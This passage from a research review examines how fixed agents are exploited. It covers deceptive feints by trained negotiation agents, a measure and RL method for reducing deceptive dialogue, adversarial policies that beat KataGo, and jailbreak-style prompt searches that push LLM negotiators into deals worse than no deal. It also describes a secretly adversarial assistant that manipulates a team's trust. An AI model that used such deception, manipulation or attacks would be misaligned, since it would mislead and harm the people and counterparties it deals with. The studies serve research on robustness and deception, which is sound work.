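Lewis and colleagues say they found many cases like this one, and conclude that their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. They give no count, so readers can't tell how often the tactic occurred or whether training made it more common than it was in the imitation model. The example also doesn't show that the feint got the agent a better deal, since the person might have accepted the same deal if the agent had asked for the hats at once. Testing this would require running the same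 scenario many times with each opening.

The transcript also cannot show that the agent intended to deceive. An agent that had simply learned to open with large demands would ask for the books too, even though they were worth zero to it, and would drop them as soon as the person objected. The planner chooses messages by the points that follow them, which doesn't require a model of what the person believes. Intent hardly matters to a trained counterparty's victim, who gets the false impression either way, but it does matter for the claim that the agent learned deception as a skill.

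A measure of deception could supply the missing rate. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) proposes one called belief misalignment. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, and the measure is how much further from the truth those beliefs moved, divided by the number of messages the speaker sent. Over 60 conversations rated by 20 people, it correlated with the human ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four older measures.

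One of the researchers' four tasks, the division of books, hats and balls, comes from Lewis and colleagues. In the others, a seller invites a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, and a charity worker asks for a donation. In eight language models that were not told to deceive, belief misalignment was lowest in the item-division task, averaging about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.40 to 0.53 in the other tasks. In a separate comparison of deception measures, the item-division task again had the lowest belief misalignment but the highest share of false statements, about 40%, so the models often made false statements without misleading the listener much. When the researchers told the models to score as many points as they could, belief misalignment in this task fell. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that pursuing points leads to feigned interest,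 although these models were not trained against a frozen partner.

The measure might also miss the tactic in the hats example. It compares the listener's beliefs at the start and at the end, and by the end the agent had truthfully said that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest.

Abdulhai and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make a model less deceptive, by rewarding it for low belief misalignment over a whole conversation. The misalignment score fell from 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned model to 0.11, a reduction of 77.6%. They did this only on the house-viewing task, so the result is not direct evidence about bargaining. The average task reward also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40, although scores varied widely between conversations.

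### People walked away

The agent with both methods outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, which Lewis and colleagues present as a win. The imitation-only agent had scored 4.7, so 4,086 practice conversations and 50 simulations per message left the agent's own score about the same. However, people who faced the agent with both methods scored 1.6 points less than those who faced the imitation-only agent. The agent with reinforcement learning alone scored 4.3 to its human partners' 5.0.

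Failed deals explain this result. When the agent with both methods reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation model. If it had closed as many deals as the imitation model at that average, it would have scored about 6.1. But it reached a deal in only 57.2% of its negotiations, because people preferred zero points to giving in to a partner that would not move.

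Lewis and colleagues noticed that the trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people. The agents also had a habit of beginning a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such words usually came near the end of the human conversations, and that the other player seldom kept bargaining after them. The agents could have learned from this that an offer that opens with agreement is likely to be accepted. Both habits are exploits in the sense of the theory, since they earned points from one particular fixed partner.

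The payment scheme may have made walking away easy. In the original data collection, workers earned 15 cents per conversation and a 5-cent bonus only for a maximum score. If the same terms applied in the tests, a person offered 4 points lost no money by refusing. A company buying a component it needs has more reason to accept a poor offer, so these tests may overstate how readily a counterparty walks away when it needs a deal.

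### A less agreeable practice partner

Chawla and colleagues traced the failure to the imitation model. Four out of five conversations in its training data ended in a deal, so it tended to agree to almost anything, and an agent trained against it never learned the consequences of a refusal. When two copies of the trained agent negotiated with each other, both kept repeating the same demands.

They tested the explanation by changing the partner. First they trained an agent against the frozen imitation model, following Lewis and colleagues' method. Then they froze that uncompromising agent and trained a new one against it with the same reward. A conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure and received zero reward. Each agent then negotiated with about 100 people recruited on the research platform Prolific.

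Selfish training against an uncompromising agent, rather than an imitation model, produced a negotiator that exploited people less without scoring lower itself. It failed to reach a deal in 9.7% of its conversations with people, compared with 19.8% for the agent trained against the imitation model. Its human partners averaged 6.18 points, compared with 4.70. Its own average was 5.90, compared with 5.58, which was not a significant difference.

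In this repeat of the experiment, the agent trained by Lewis and colleagues' method outscored people, 5.58 to 4.70, whereas the original agent had lost 4.3 to 5.0. The two groups recruited and paid their participants differently, and the averages have standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points. The result therefore seems to depend on which people take part. The failed deals appear in both studies.

Chawla and colleagues also trained agents with a reward that subtracts 0.75 points for each point of difference between the two scores, whichever side is ahead. These fair-minded agents failed to reach a deal with people only 5% to 6% of the time, whichever partner they had trained against. The selfish agents that had met few refusals in training took advantage of the fair-minded agents, but scored very little when they negotiated with each other.

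The researchers would have preferred to train against a variety of partners, but they report that training became unstable when they did not keep the partner fixed, as Lewis and colleagues had found.

Stronger language models may cope better with a partner that keeps changing. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tested true self-play with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a slightly modified version of the item-division game. In each round, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations that scored above average. After ten rounds, its average score against people had risen from 0.8 to 4.9. People could still understand it, although its conversations were shorter and its vocabulary smaller.

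The model learned basic competence but very little about exploitation. Before training, it reached a valid deal with itself in 6.8% of games, often failing because it invented items or broke the rules. The rate rose to 96.4% after training, but Liao and colleagues saw no sign that the model had picked up negotiating tactics. It reached a deal in 76.5% of its games with people. The people earned 20 cents per point, so they had a reason to accept small gains, and the researchers attribute some of the failures to human error.

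Liao and colleagues also tried a strictly competitive version, in which each player's reward is its own points minus the other player's. The models learned to reach deals with copies of themselves, but they didn't improve against GPT-4, and in early trials they routinely failed to reach deals with people. Training against a single partner had fitted them to that partner, even though the partner was learning too.

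### Adversaries trained on a model of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) studied simple choice tasks. They collected people's choices in an ordinary version of each task and trained a small neural network to predict them. They then froze the network, trained an adversary against it by reinforcement learning, and tested the adversary on new participants. Most of the advantage it had gained against the network carried over to real people.

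In one task, a person chooses between two squares 100 times and sees after each choice whether it earned a reward. The adversary wants the person to prefer one square, the target, but must assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so someone who knew the totals would have no reason to prefer either. The adversary learned to place the target's rewards on turns when the person was likely to choose it, and the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that one. When a person tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try of the other square, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

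The frozen model chose the target 76.4% of the time, and the 157 people who faced the adversary chose it 70% of the time. Relative to the 50% one might expect from equal rewards, the adversary's effect on people was about three-quarters of its effect on the model.

The third task, a trust game, is closer to bargaining. The person plays an investor who receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and may give any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor gives 10 and the trustee returns a third of the 30, each ends the round with 20. The adversary played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

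An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When people invested little in the early rounds, it returned up to 75% to win them over. It earned significantly more from 209 people than a trustee that repaid at random did, and only slightly less than it had earned from the model it was trained against. A second adversary, trained to make the two sides' total earnings equal, also succeeded.

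This result differs sharply from that of *Deal or No Deal?*, where training and planning gained the agent 2.9 points against the frozen model and nothing against people. The two studies measure different things, so their numbers can't be compared exactly, but their training data suggests a reason for the difference. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their trust-game model on 232 people who had faced random repayments, some of which must have been mean. Its data therefore showed that people invest less when they are treated badly. Lewis and colleagues trained their imitation model on people who mostly treated each other reasonably, so its responses to a stubborn partner were guesswork.

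Dezfouli and colleagues note that an adversary pushes the model into situations that ordinary data do not cover, where its predictions may be poor. They kept their networks small to limit the problem. They also suggest collecting new data from people who have faced the adversary, retraining the model, and repeating until the adversary works. They expect this would often succeed but did not try it.

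People also have more ways to surprise an adversary in free conversation than when choosing between two squares. Someone choosing squares can't argue, refuse to play, or even notice that anyone is working against them. The investor in the trust game can at least stop investing, and the adversary in that game learned not to drive the investor to do so.

The most informative test for fixed software agents is a preliminary one in which Dezfouli and colleagues replaced the people with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. They trained a network to imitate the algorithm, using data from 1,000 simulated players, and then trained an adversary against the imitation. The adversary got the imitation to choose the target option 73.8% of the time and the real algorithm 73.4%. Someone who can only observe a program's ordinary behaviour may be able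 to build a copy good enough to train an adversary against. However, the algorithm was far simpler than a language model and had only two options to choose from.

The adversaries were also specific to the learners they were trained against. In the supplementary results from Dezfouli and colleagues, the target's share was 55.2% when the adversary trained on people played against Q-learning, and 58.1% when the adversary trained on Q-learning played against the model of people. Both figures are much closer to 50% than to what each adversary achieved against the learner it was trained on.

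More recent work has taken the same approach to groups of people working with an AI assistant. In *Learning to Lie*, the assistant is secretly adversarial. It models how the team members' trust in it changes, and uses this to steer them towards worse decisions. The assistant was able to harm the team both with a model based on psychological theory and with one learned from data.

### Several fixed opponents at once

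Much research on automated negotiation leaves out language. The agents exchange formal offers over several issues, such as price and delivery date, and accept or reject them. A learner can therefore gain an advantage only through the timing and content of its offers. Renting, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an agent against a set of fixed opponents, on randomly generated problems with 200 to 1,000 possible outcomes and a deadline of 40 rounds.

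The first set had four simple opponents. Three lower their demands as the deadline approaches, one early, one late and one at a steady rate. The fourth makes random offers and accepts any offer worth more than 0.6 of its best outcome. After two million training steps, the learner did well against all four, including on problems that were not in its training.

The researchers then added the entries from a 2022 competition for negotiating agents to the set of opponents and repeated the training. The learner's results fell sharply against every opponent, even the four it had beaten before. It recorded only the latest offers and how often each option had come up, so it could not tell opponents apart well enough and had to use much the same approach with all of them.

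The competition agents were also harder to learn from. Renting and colleagues describe them as often playing a game of chicken, in which each side holds out until the deadline, hoping the other will give way. A learner facing them makes many offers that change nothing before making a move that earns anything, so it learns little from each session.

Renting and colleagues wanted one agent that could handle every opponent, and did not train a separate learner against each competition entry, so their result doesn't show that the competition agents are safe from a trained counterparty. A learner trained against a single opponent would not need to tell opponents apart, though it would still wait a long time for its first reward.

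## Experiments on game-playing systems: weak players that beat superhuman ones

Competitive games give clearer evidence about attacks on fixed agents than bargaining does. A game has a winner, so a program that outplays every professional has clearly made a mistake if it loses to a beginner-level opponent. Researchers have produced such losses in simulated robot contests and in the board game Go by training adversarial policies, which are strategies that win by triggering a fixed opponent's mistakes without playing well in general.

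### A blocker that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues attacked players that another team had trained for contests between simulated robots. In one contest, You Shall Not Pass, a runner and a blocker with human-like bodies start face to face, and the runner wins by reaching a finish line. Other contests include a penalty shoot-out and a form of sumo wrestling, which a player wins by staying up after the other has fallen. Each robot senses its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

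The players had learned by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, over 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the players and trained each attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The attacker got a reward only at the end of a contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

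As the blocker in You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86% of contests, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker, which had learned by self-play. The attacker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers replaced what the runner saw of its opponent with a fixed, typical position. This blindfolded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of contests, but it beat the attacker in 99%. The attacker had therefore been winning because of what the runner saw, since its body on the floor barely obstructed a runner that couldn't see it.

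In You Shall Not Pass, strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner. A blocker that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of contests. The runner was vulnerable to the specific strange behaviour that a blocker had learned through training.

The sumo results were weaker. An attacker that falls over loses at once, so instead of lying on the floor it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three wrestlers it faced fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of contests. Against the other two, the attackers won 62% and 45% of contests, less than the best ordinary opponents did. When the researchers replaced the human-like bodies with four-legged ones, the attackers did much worse. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of what it sees. It takes 15 numbers to describe the position of a four-legged opponent and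 24 to describe that of a human-like one. The two bodies differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive. If the pattern holds more widely, a negotiating agent that reads free text may be more vulnerable than one that reads only prices, because its counterparty controls much more of what it reads.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

These robots run and wrestle worse than people do, so their failures might reflect mediocre training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked a much stronger player, KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

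KataGo has a neural network that proposes likely moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. Before each move it can also search, playing out possible continuations and judging them with the network. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and that it plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits.

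The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It trained by playing repeatedly against a frozen KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The attacker searched before each move, as KataGo does. A Go program normally assumes that its opponent will play as the program itself would. The attacker's search instead ran KataGo's network on KataGo's turns and drew a move from its output, so the attacker could plan around the moves KataGo was likely to make, including bad ones. The planner in *Deal or No Deal?* also simulated both sides of the dialogue, but it used a model that imitated human negotiators rather than the actual opponent's network.

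This method ignores KataGo's own search, so it underestimates KataGo when KataGo looks ahead. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of these points, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. The researchers mostly used the faster version, which lost the attacker some games. A Go expert on the team examined ten losses. In four, the attacker could have taken the decisive stones at once or on its next turn but delayed, in some cases because its search assumed that KataGo would not defend them.

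The attacker's network started with random weights, and a random player loses every game to KataGo. Timbers and colleagues' chess attacker got stuck at this stage against stronger opponents. The first of Wang and colleagues' two remedies came from KataGo's training method, which also has the network predict things such as who will own each point at the end of the game. The attacker could learn to make these predictions even from games it lost.

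The second remedy was a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers publish saved versions from throughout its training. The attacker began against an early version without search and moved on to a later one each time it won more than half its games. Once it reached the strongest version, the researchers increased that version's search in steps from 2 visits to 131,072. After the first of these steps, the attacker had to win 75% of its games before moving up.

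### Tricking the program into passing

The first attack used the rule for ending a game. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Human players then agree which stray stones could not have survived and remove them. The computer rules KataGo was using skip that step, and an area counts for a player only if no enemy stones remain in it.

The attacker fenced off one corner for itself and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo had time to capture the scattered stones, but it passed. The attacker then passed too, and the game ended with the corner counting for the attacker and most of KataGo's territory counting for neither player. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and its margin at about 135 points on average, but KataGo lost by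 an average of 86 points once the attacker passed.

A human would also stop playing in a position already won, but this courtesy doesn't seem to explain KataGo's behavior. Wang and colleagues had switched off the features that make KataGo play in this friendly way, and it had trained under these scoring rules more often than under any other set.

This attack took 20.4 GPU-days to train on V100 graphics processors, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. When KataGo searched with 8 visits, the attack won 15% of games, or 88% with the accurate model of KataGo's search. At 32 visits, it failed altogether.

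The researchers then patched KataGo with a rule against passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. A new attacker trained against the patched version found a different weakness, which also exists in the unpatched program.

### The ring of stones

The second attack depends on how captures work. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the grid lines form a group. If the opponent occupies every empty point next to the group, the whole group comes off the board. A player can lose dozens of stones in a single move.

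The attacker first places a few stones that look lost. KataGo surrounds them with stones that join into a closed ring. The attacker then slowly builds a second wall around the ring. The stones in the middle become useful again because they take up points the ring needs to survive. If KataGo doesn't break out or capture something in time, the attacker fills the last empty points and removes the whole ring.

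The expert described one such game, against a KataGo using 1,600 visits. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chance passed 90% before move 10, and a strong human in its position would also have had a large advantage. The attacker started its small group, a square of four stones, at move 20, and from move 74 it spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that the expert thought someone who had played for only a few months might find. KataGo played elsewhere and lost. In most of the attacker's wins, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed one move before the capture.

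David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it have trouble judging groups that loop back on themselves, which are very rare in normal games. Wang and colleagues tested this idea by taking positions with such a group and changing one or two stones to break the loop. The changes barely affected who was winning or which move was best, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Lewis and colleagues' imitation model had a similar problem, as it had seen few refusals and responded badly to a partner that kept refusing.

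### How much search it takes to escape

The ring attack beat KataGo at every search budget the researchers tried. The patched version in the table cannot pass too early.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
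| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer. The last two win rates come from 50 games each, so they could be off by about 10 percentage points either way, but the attacker clearly won most of the time.

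Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, although it needed only about a million training games compared with KataGo's 57 million. Most of the compute was used late in training, when every move by the attacker's opponent required a long search. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

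More search helps the victim. The expert picked ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an early version of the attacker, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

The attacker adapted to opponents that looked further ahead. In wins by the attacker's early version, KataGo's decisive mistake came about 6.4 moves before the capture. When the final version beat a KataGo using 10 million visits, the mistake came about 8.4 moves before the capture, so KataGo had to look further ahead to notice it. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and let it search each for 1 billion visits, but it chose a losing move in all five. KataGo's developers have since trained it on ring positions, with partial success.

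### Losing to beginners

Both Go attackers are bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat the passing attacker easily and won two games against the ring attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team then put the ring attacker on KGS, a public Go server, for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and ended up ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

The tests against human players were slightly unfair to the attacker, because its search still assumed that they would move like KataGo. The researchers doubt that an accurate model of human players would have made much difference. Against a patched KataGo using 4,096 visits, the attacker did best with between 128 and 600 visits, and searching more didn't help. Its network was also far smaller than KataGo's and took nearly 50 times less computation per position.

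As in rock-paper-scissors, the results are circular. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats any human, and human novices beat the attacker. A ranking by average results would not show this, because the attacker would finish near the bottom of any ordinary tournament. An owner who judged a negotiating agent's counterparties by their general record might likewise dismiss the one that does the most damage.

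Stronger versions of KataGo weren't always harder to exploit. The final ring attacker did well against the strongest version but poorly against a much earlier and weaker one. According to the expert, the weak version was no better at recognizing the trap, but it made many defensive moves when it was far ahead, whether or not it needed them, and some of these happened to save the ring. Earlier in its training, the attacker had beaten that weak version by other means. Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions have their own weaknesses.

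### Other programs and human imitators

Wang and colleagues also ran the ring attacker, without retraining, against two other Go programs that play above human level. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs. The attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so its predictions were often wrong.

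People transferred the attack more successfully. The Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to set the same trap without a computer's help. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, a version of KataGo unconnected with the research team. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would win practically every game against any opponent. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each was using 100,000 visits. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several programs, including ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

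The expert's record isn't directly comparable with the attacker's 6.1%, because most of his reported games were against a version of KataGo. Still, unlike the attacker, he had no access to KataGo's network and didn't need thousands of practice games. Once the search had found the weakness, a person could understand it and use it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could develop an attack on an open program and then use it on a closed one.

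KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse games. Many of the experts who used it were trying to win, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either weakness before a training run found it.

### A target that became harder to exploit

The Liar's Poker program Solly appears to show the opposite. In Liar's Poker, each player holds a few hidden digits. Players take turns bidding on how often some digit occurs across all hands, and each must raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone challenges, the bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid is right and pays each one unit if it is wrong. A bidder can escape a challenge once by bidding higher.

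In the three-player version of the test by Dewey and colleagues, each learner played against two frozen copies of Solly. The learners won about 1.0 unit per round on average when Solly had trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 when it had trained much longer. A player who won every round with a successful bid would average 2 units.

The learning method was the same each time, so the fall from 1.0 to 0.25 fairly reflects the difference between the copies. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, likewise recommends testing every fighting-game agent with the same learning algorithm and settings. Long self-play did make Solly harder for this kind of learner to exploit.

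Solly was still exploitable. Liar's Poker is zero-sum, so if Solly's strategy occupied all three seats, its average winnings over the seats would be zero. A learner that won 0.25 had therefore found a better strategy against Solly than Solly's own. In the two-player game, the trained learner won about 12 units per 100 hands from Solly. Human experts, some of whom had played for high stakes on Wall Street, won about 4, but they played only 100 hands and the margin of error was 10.

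The game was also small. Each player held three digits, each 1, 2 or 3, so there were only ten different hands if order is ignored. The researchers estimated that their three-player game had about 10^17 possible states, whereas Go has roughly 10^172. Self-play probably covers most of the situations that matter in the smaller game, but in Go, something as simple as a ring of stones can remain rare through tens of millions of games.

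The learner practised for one million steps, while Solly had trained on billions of hands. It also didn't search using Solly's own network, as the Go attacker did with KataGo's. A different algorithm or much longer practice might have found more to exploit. Ding suggests testing agents against human players as well as learned exploiters.

The Go experiments show that a weak attack can make a program look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues also tried simple scripted attacks, including one that played random moves around the edge of the board. It won every game against an intermediate version of KataGo without search, 45% of games against the strongest version when KataGo played black, and almost none against the patched program. If the researchers had relied on this attack, they would have seen the same decline as in Liar's Poker. But the ring attack won all 1,048 games against the same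 patched program without search.

### How far the comparison with bargaining holds

A fixed negotiating agent is in much the same position as KataGo was before anyone trained against it. Its owner knows how well it does on average against ordinary counterparties, but the Go and robot results give no reason to think a good average rules out an easy way to beat it. Gleave and colleagues cite negotiation as one motivation for studying such attacks, since a negotiator can change what the other side sees only through what it says and offers. The attacker also doesn't need to be a good negotiator in general.

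The first limit of the comparison is that bargaining is not zero-sum. A Go program that loses from a winning position has made a mistake, but a bargaining agent can do badly without making one. Gleave and colleagues left out cooperative tasks such as driving because even the best possible policy there may be exploitable. A driver who brakes for a reckless one loses time but is right to brake. Similarly, a seller with a cost of 40 is right to accept 45 from a buyer who truly will not pay more.

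Confusing a negotiating agent doesn't always help the counterparty. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker wins if the runner falls over for any reason. But a buyer who confuses a seller's agent so badly that it writes nonsense gets no deal and no surplus. The buyer needs the agent to make mistakes that lead to a low price, and those may be rarer.

Go also has exact rules. A computer can list every legal move, play out a game without involving anyone else, and determine with certainty who won. The attacker's search relied on all of this. Negotiation in free text has no list of legal moves, and a buyer can make any claim, true or false. An attacker has far more moves to search and a harder time predicting where each leads, which makes an attack more difficult, but there are also many more possible weaknesses to find.

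The passing attack has a closer counterpart in negotiation. It worked because KataGo judged the position differently from how the rules would score it. A negotiating agent could make a similar mistake if a buyer discussed 60 for one day in messages but formally offered 60 for two days.

The largest difference between Go and negotiation is that a negotiator can leave. KataGo could only play on or resign, and resigning is a loss. A seller's agent can end the talks without penalty, and a price floor in software lets it detect the worst outcome, whereas KataGo did not detect that it was about to lose even with a billion visits of search. But the agent has to rely on its own reading of the conversation to decide how far above the floor to hold out, and a trained counterparty writes half of that conversation.

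## Experiments with automated prompt search against language-model negotiators

To get better deals from language-model negotiators, researchers first wrote the counterparty's instructions by hand and later used search procedures to write them. By 2026, a short search could find instructions that made several well-known models accept deals worse for them than no deal.

### Tactics written by hand

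NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games for language models, gave early evidence that tone alone can change the result. In one game, the first player has $100 to divide with the second. They exchange offers over several rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) kept OpenAI's GPT-4 with plain instructions as the first player and gave a second copy of GPT-4 one of two personas. One persona was sly and insulted its opponent, and the other faked desperation and begged.

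With plain instructions, the second player almost never got more than half the money. The insulting version got more than half in 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff stayed at about $49 because some of its games ended without a deal. Bianchi and colleagues report that pretending to be desperate could raise a player's payoff by 20%.

GPT-4 also made concessions in response to a partner's mistakes. In one game it offered the older GPT-3.5 an even split, and GPT-3.5 replied with proposals that made no sense under the rules. GPT-4 corrected the mistake each time but also raised its offer, first to $60 and then to $70. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that an adversary could make such errors on purpose.

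### A search over emotions

In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) automated the choice of a buyer's emotional tone. On every turn, the buyer's instructions include a line naming its current state, which is either neutral or one of six emotions, such as anger or sadness. A grid of 49 probabilities sets how likely each state is, given the previous one. The search starts with a population of these grids, has a buyer negotiate with each, and builds the next generation by mixing and randomly altering the emotion sequences of the best scorers. A buyer scores zero without a deal. Otherwise its score rises with its savings and falls slightly with each extra round.

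The sellers ran on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3.1 and had no emotional instructions. The 20 test cases came from a collection of negotiations over online classified ads, with prices from $50 to $5,000. Buyers' savings rose from 11.4% after one iteration of the search to 35.4% after three and 41.7% after five, then levelled off. The share of talks that ended in a deal rose from 90% to 100%.

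Among the sellers, GPT-5-mini conceded more to buyers who stayed angry or disgusted, while DeepSeek-V3.1 conceded more to buyers who stayed sad or fearful. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly reacted to any constant emotion, but buyers with an evolved sequence of emotions still got better prices from it.

It is hard to tell how much the sellers lost, because Long and colleagues define savings in one place as the price cut as a percentage of the seller's first price, and in another as a percentage of the gap between that price and the seller's cost. For an item with an asking price of $100 and a cost of $60, savings of 41.7% would mean a price of $58.30 under the first definition and $83.32 under the second. They also count an agreement as a deal only if the price covers the seller's cost, so the study could not have recorded a sale at a loss.

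The researchers print examples of false deadlines and false claims about demand, and say the agents learned these tactics through the search. But the messages come from the sellers, whose instructions never changed, so the tactics can't have come from the search.

### Searching for profit alone

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one that attacked KataGo) let the search change anything about how the counterparty talks. They used four games, each with a limit of ten turns:

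- In ultimatum bargaining, two players divide 100 units. Each has a private cost of 30, which it subtracts from its share, so an even split leaves each with a surplus of 20. Without an agreement, both get zero.
- Bilateral trade is the processor rental from the earlier sections.
- In the first-price auction, two bidders each value an item at 30. They can talk before each submits one sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays what it bid.
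- In the provision-point game, two contributors each gain 70 if they fund a project that costs 100. Neither sees what the other has committed. If the total falls short, both get their money back.

GPT-5.2 was the attacker throughout. The targets were GPT-5.2 itself, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-4.6 and Kimi-K2. Each side began with short instructions to maximise its own payoff, along with the rules, its role and its private value. The instructions also included a reminder that it did not need to reveal private information. The search changed only the attacker's instructions.

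The search procedure came from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules. In the original method, a second language model judges how well each prompt works. Wang and colleagues instead scored each prompt by the attacker's average surplus.

With the settings given earlier (a pool of four, three variants of each, five rounds), the search tries 12 candidates per round, or 60 in all. If it begins with a single set of instructions, the first two rounds have only 3 and 9 candidates, and the total is 48. Parents drop out of the pool even when they outscore all their variants, so the best score can fall from one round to the next. The winner is the best candidate of the final round.

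Wang and colleagues do not report how many sessions each candidate played. For the final comparison, they ran 20 sessions with the attacker's original instructions and 20 with the winning ones.

### Deals worse than no deal

In ultimatum bargaining, as in the processor rental, a deal leaves 40 units to share, so if an attacker's surplus is above 40, the target accepted a loss. The table gives average surplus per session, except in the last column, which is an inference explained below.

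| Target | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Target after search | Sessions with a deal (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 100% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 100% |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 100% |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 65% |

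Before the search, the attacker did little better than an even split against any target. Afterwards, it averaged above 40 against five of the six. GPT-OSS-120B apparently agreed in all 20 sessions to take 5 units and leave the attacker 95, although its costs were 30.

The inference in the last column assumes that the attacker's and targets' surpluses come from the same sessions. The targets' surpluses come from the starting point of the team's later defence experiment, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether those were the same sessions. If they were, the two sides' average surpluses should add up to 40 times the share of sessions that ended in a deal. For five targets, the sum is exactly 40, so every session would have ended in a deal. For GPT-5.2, the sum is 26, or 65% of 40, which implies 13 deals in 20 sessions. The attacker's surplus in those deals would average about 60, so it would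 have taken about 90 of the 100 units, and GPT-5.2 would have lost about 20 per deal.

The reported 95% confidence interval supports this reading. It is about 13.8 on either side of the average, which is what thirteen sessions at 60 and seven at zero would give.

Judged only by the attacker's surplus, GPT-5.2 therefore looks more robust than it was. It seems to have refused about a third of the time and accepted very bad deals otherwise. Kimi-K2 let the attacker earn slightly more on average but lost only 2.40 per session, compared with 13.10 for GPT-5.2, so it would have been the better choice for an owner in this game.

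### The other three games

The attacker's average surplus rose in all 18 pairings of a target with one of the other games:

| Target | First-price auction | Bilateral trade | Provision-point game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.20 to 29.15 | 29.10 to 60.26 | 14.50 to 70.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.49 to 20.49 | 25.65 to 48.75 | 21.00 to 45.50 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.80 to 24.05 | 24.55 to 48.50 | 17.25 to 39.00 |
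| GLM-4.6 | 9.15 to 27.60 | 24.80 to 45.25 | 16.00 to 37.75 |
| Kimi-K2 | 4.45 to 27.35 | 19.68 to 40.50 | 19.75 to 30.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.62 to 16.80 | 17.85 to 36.75 | 16.50 to 31.30 |

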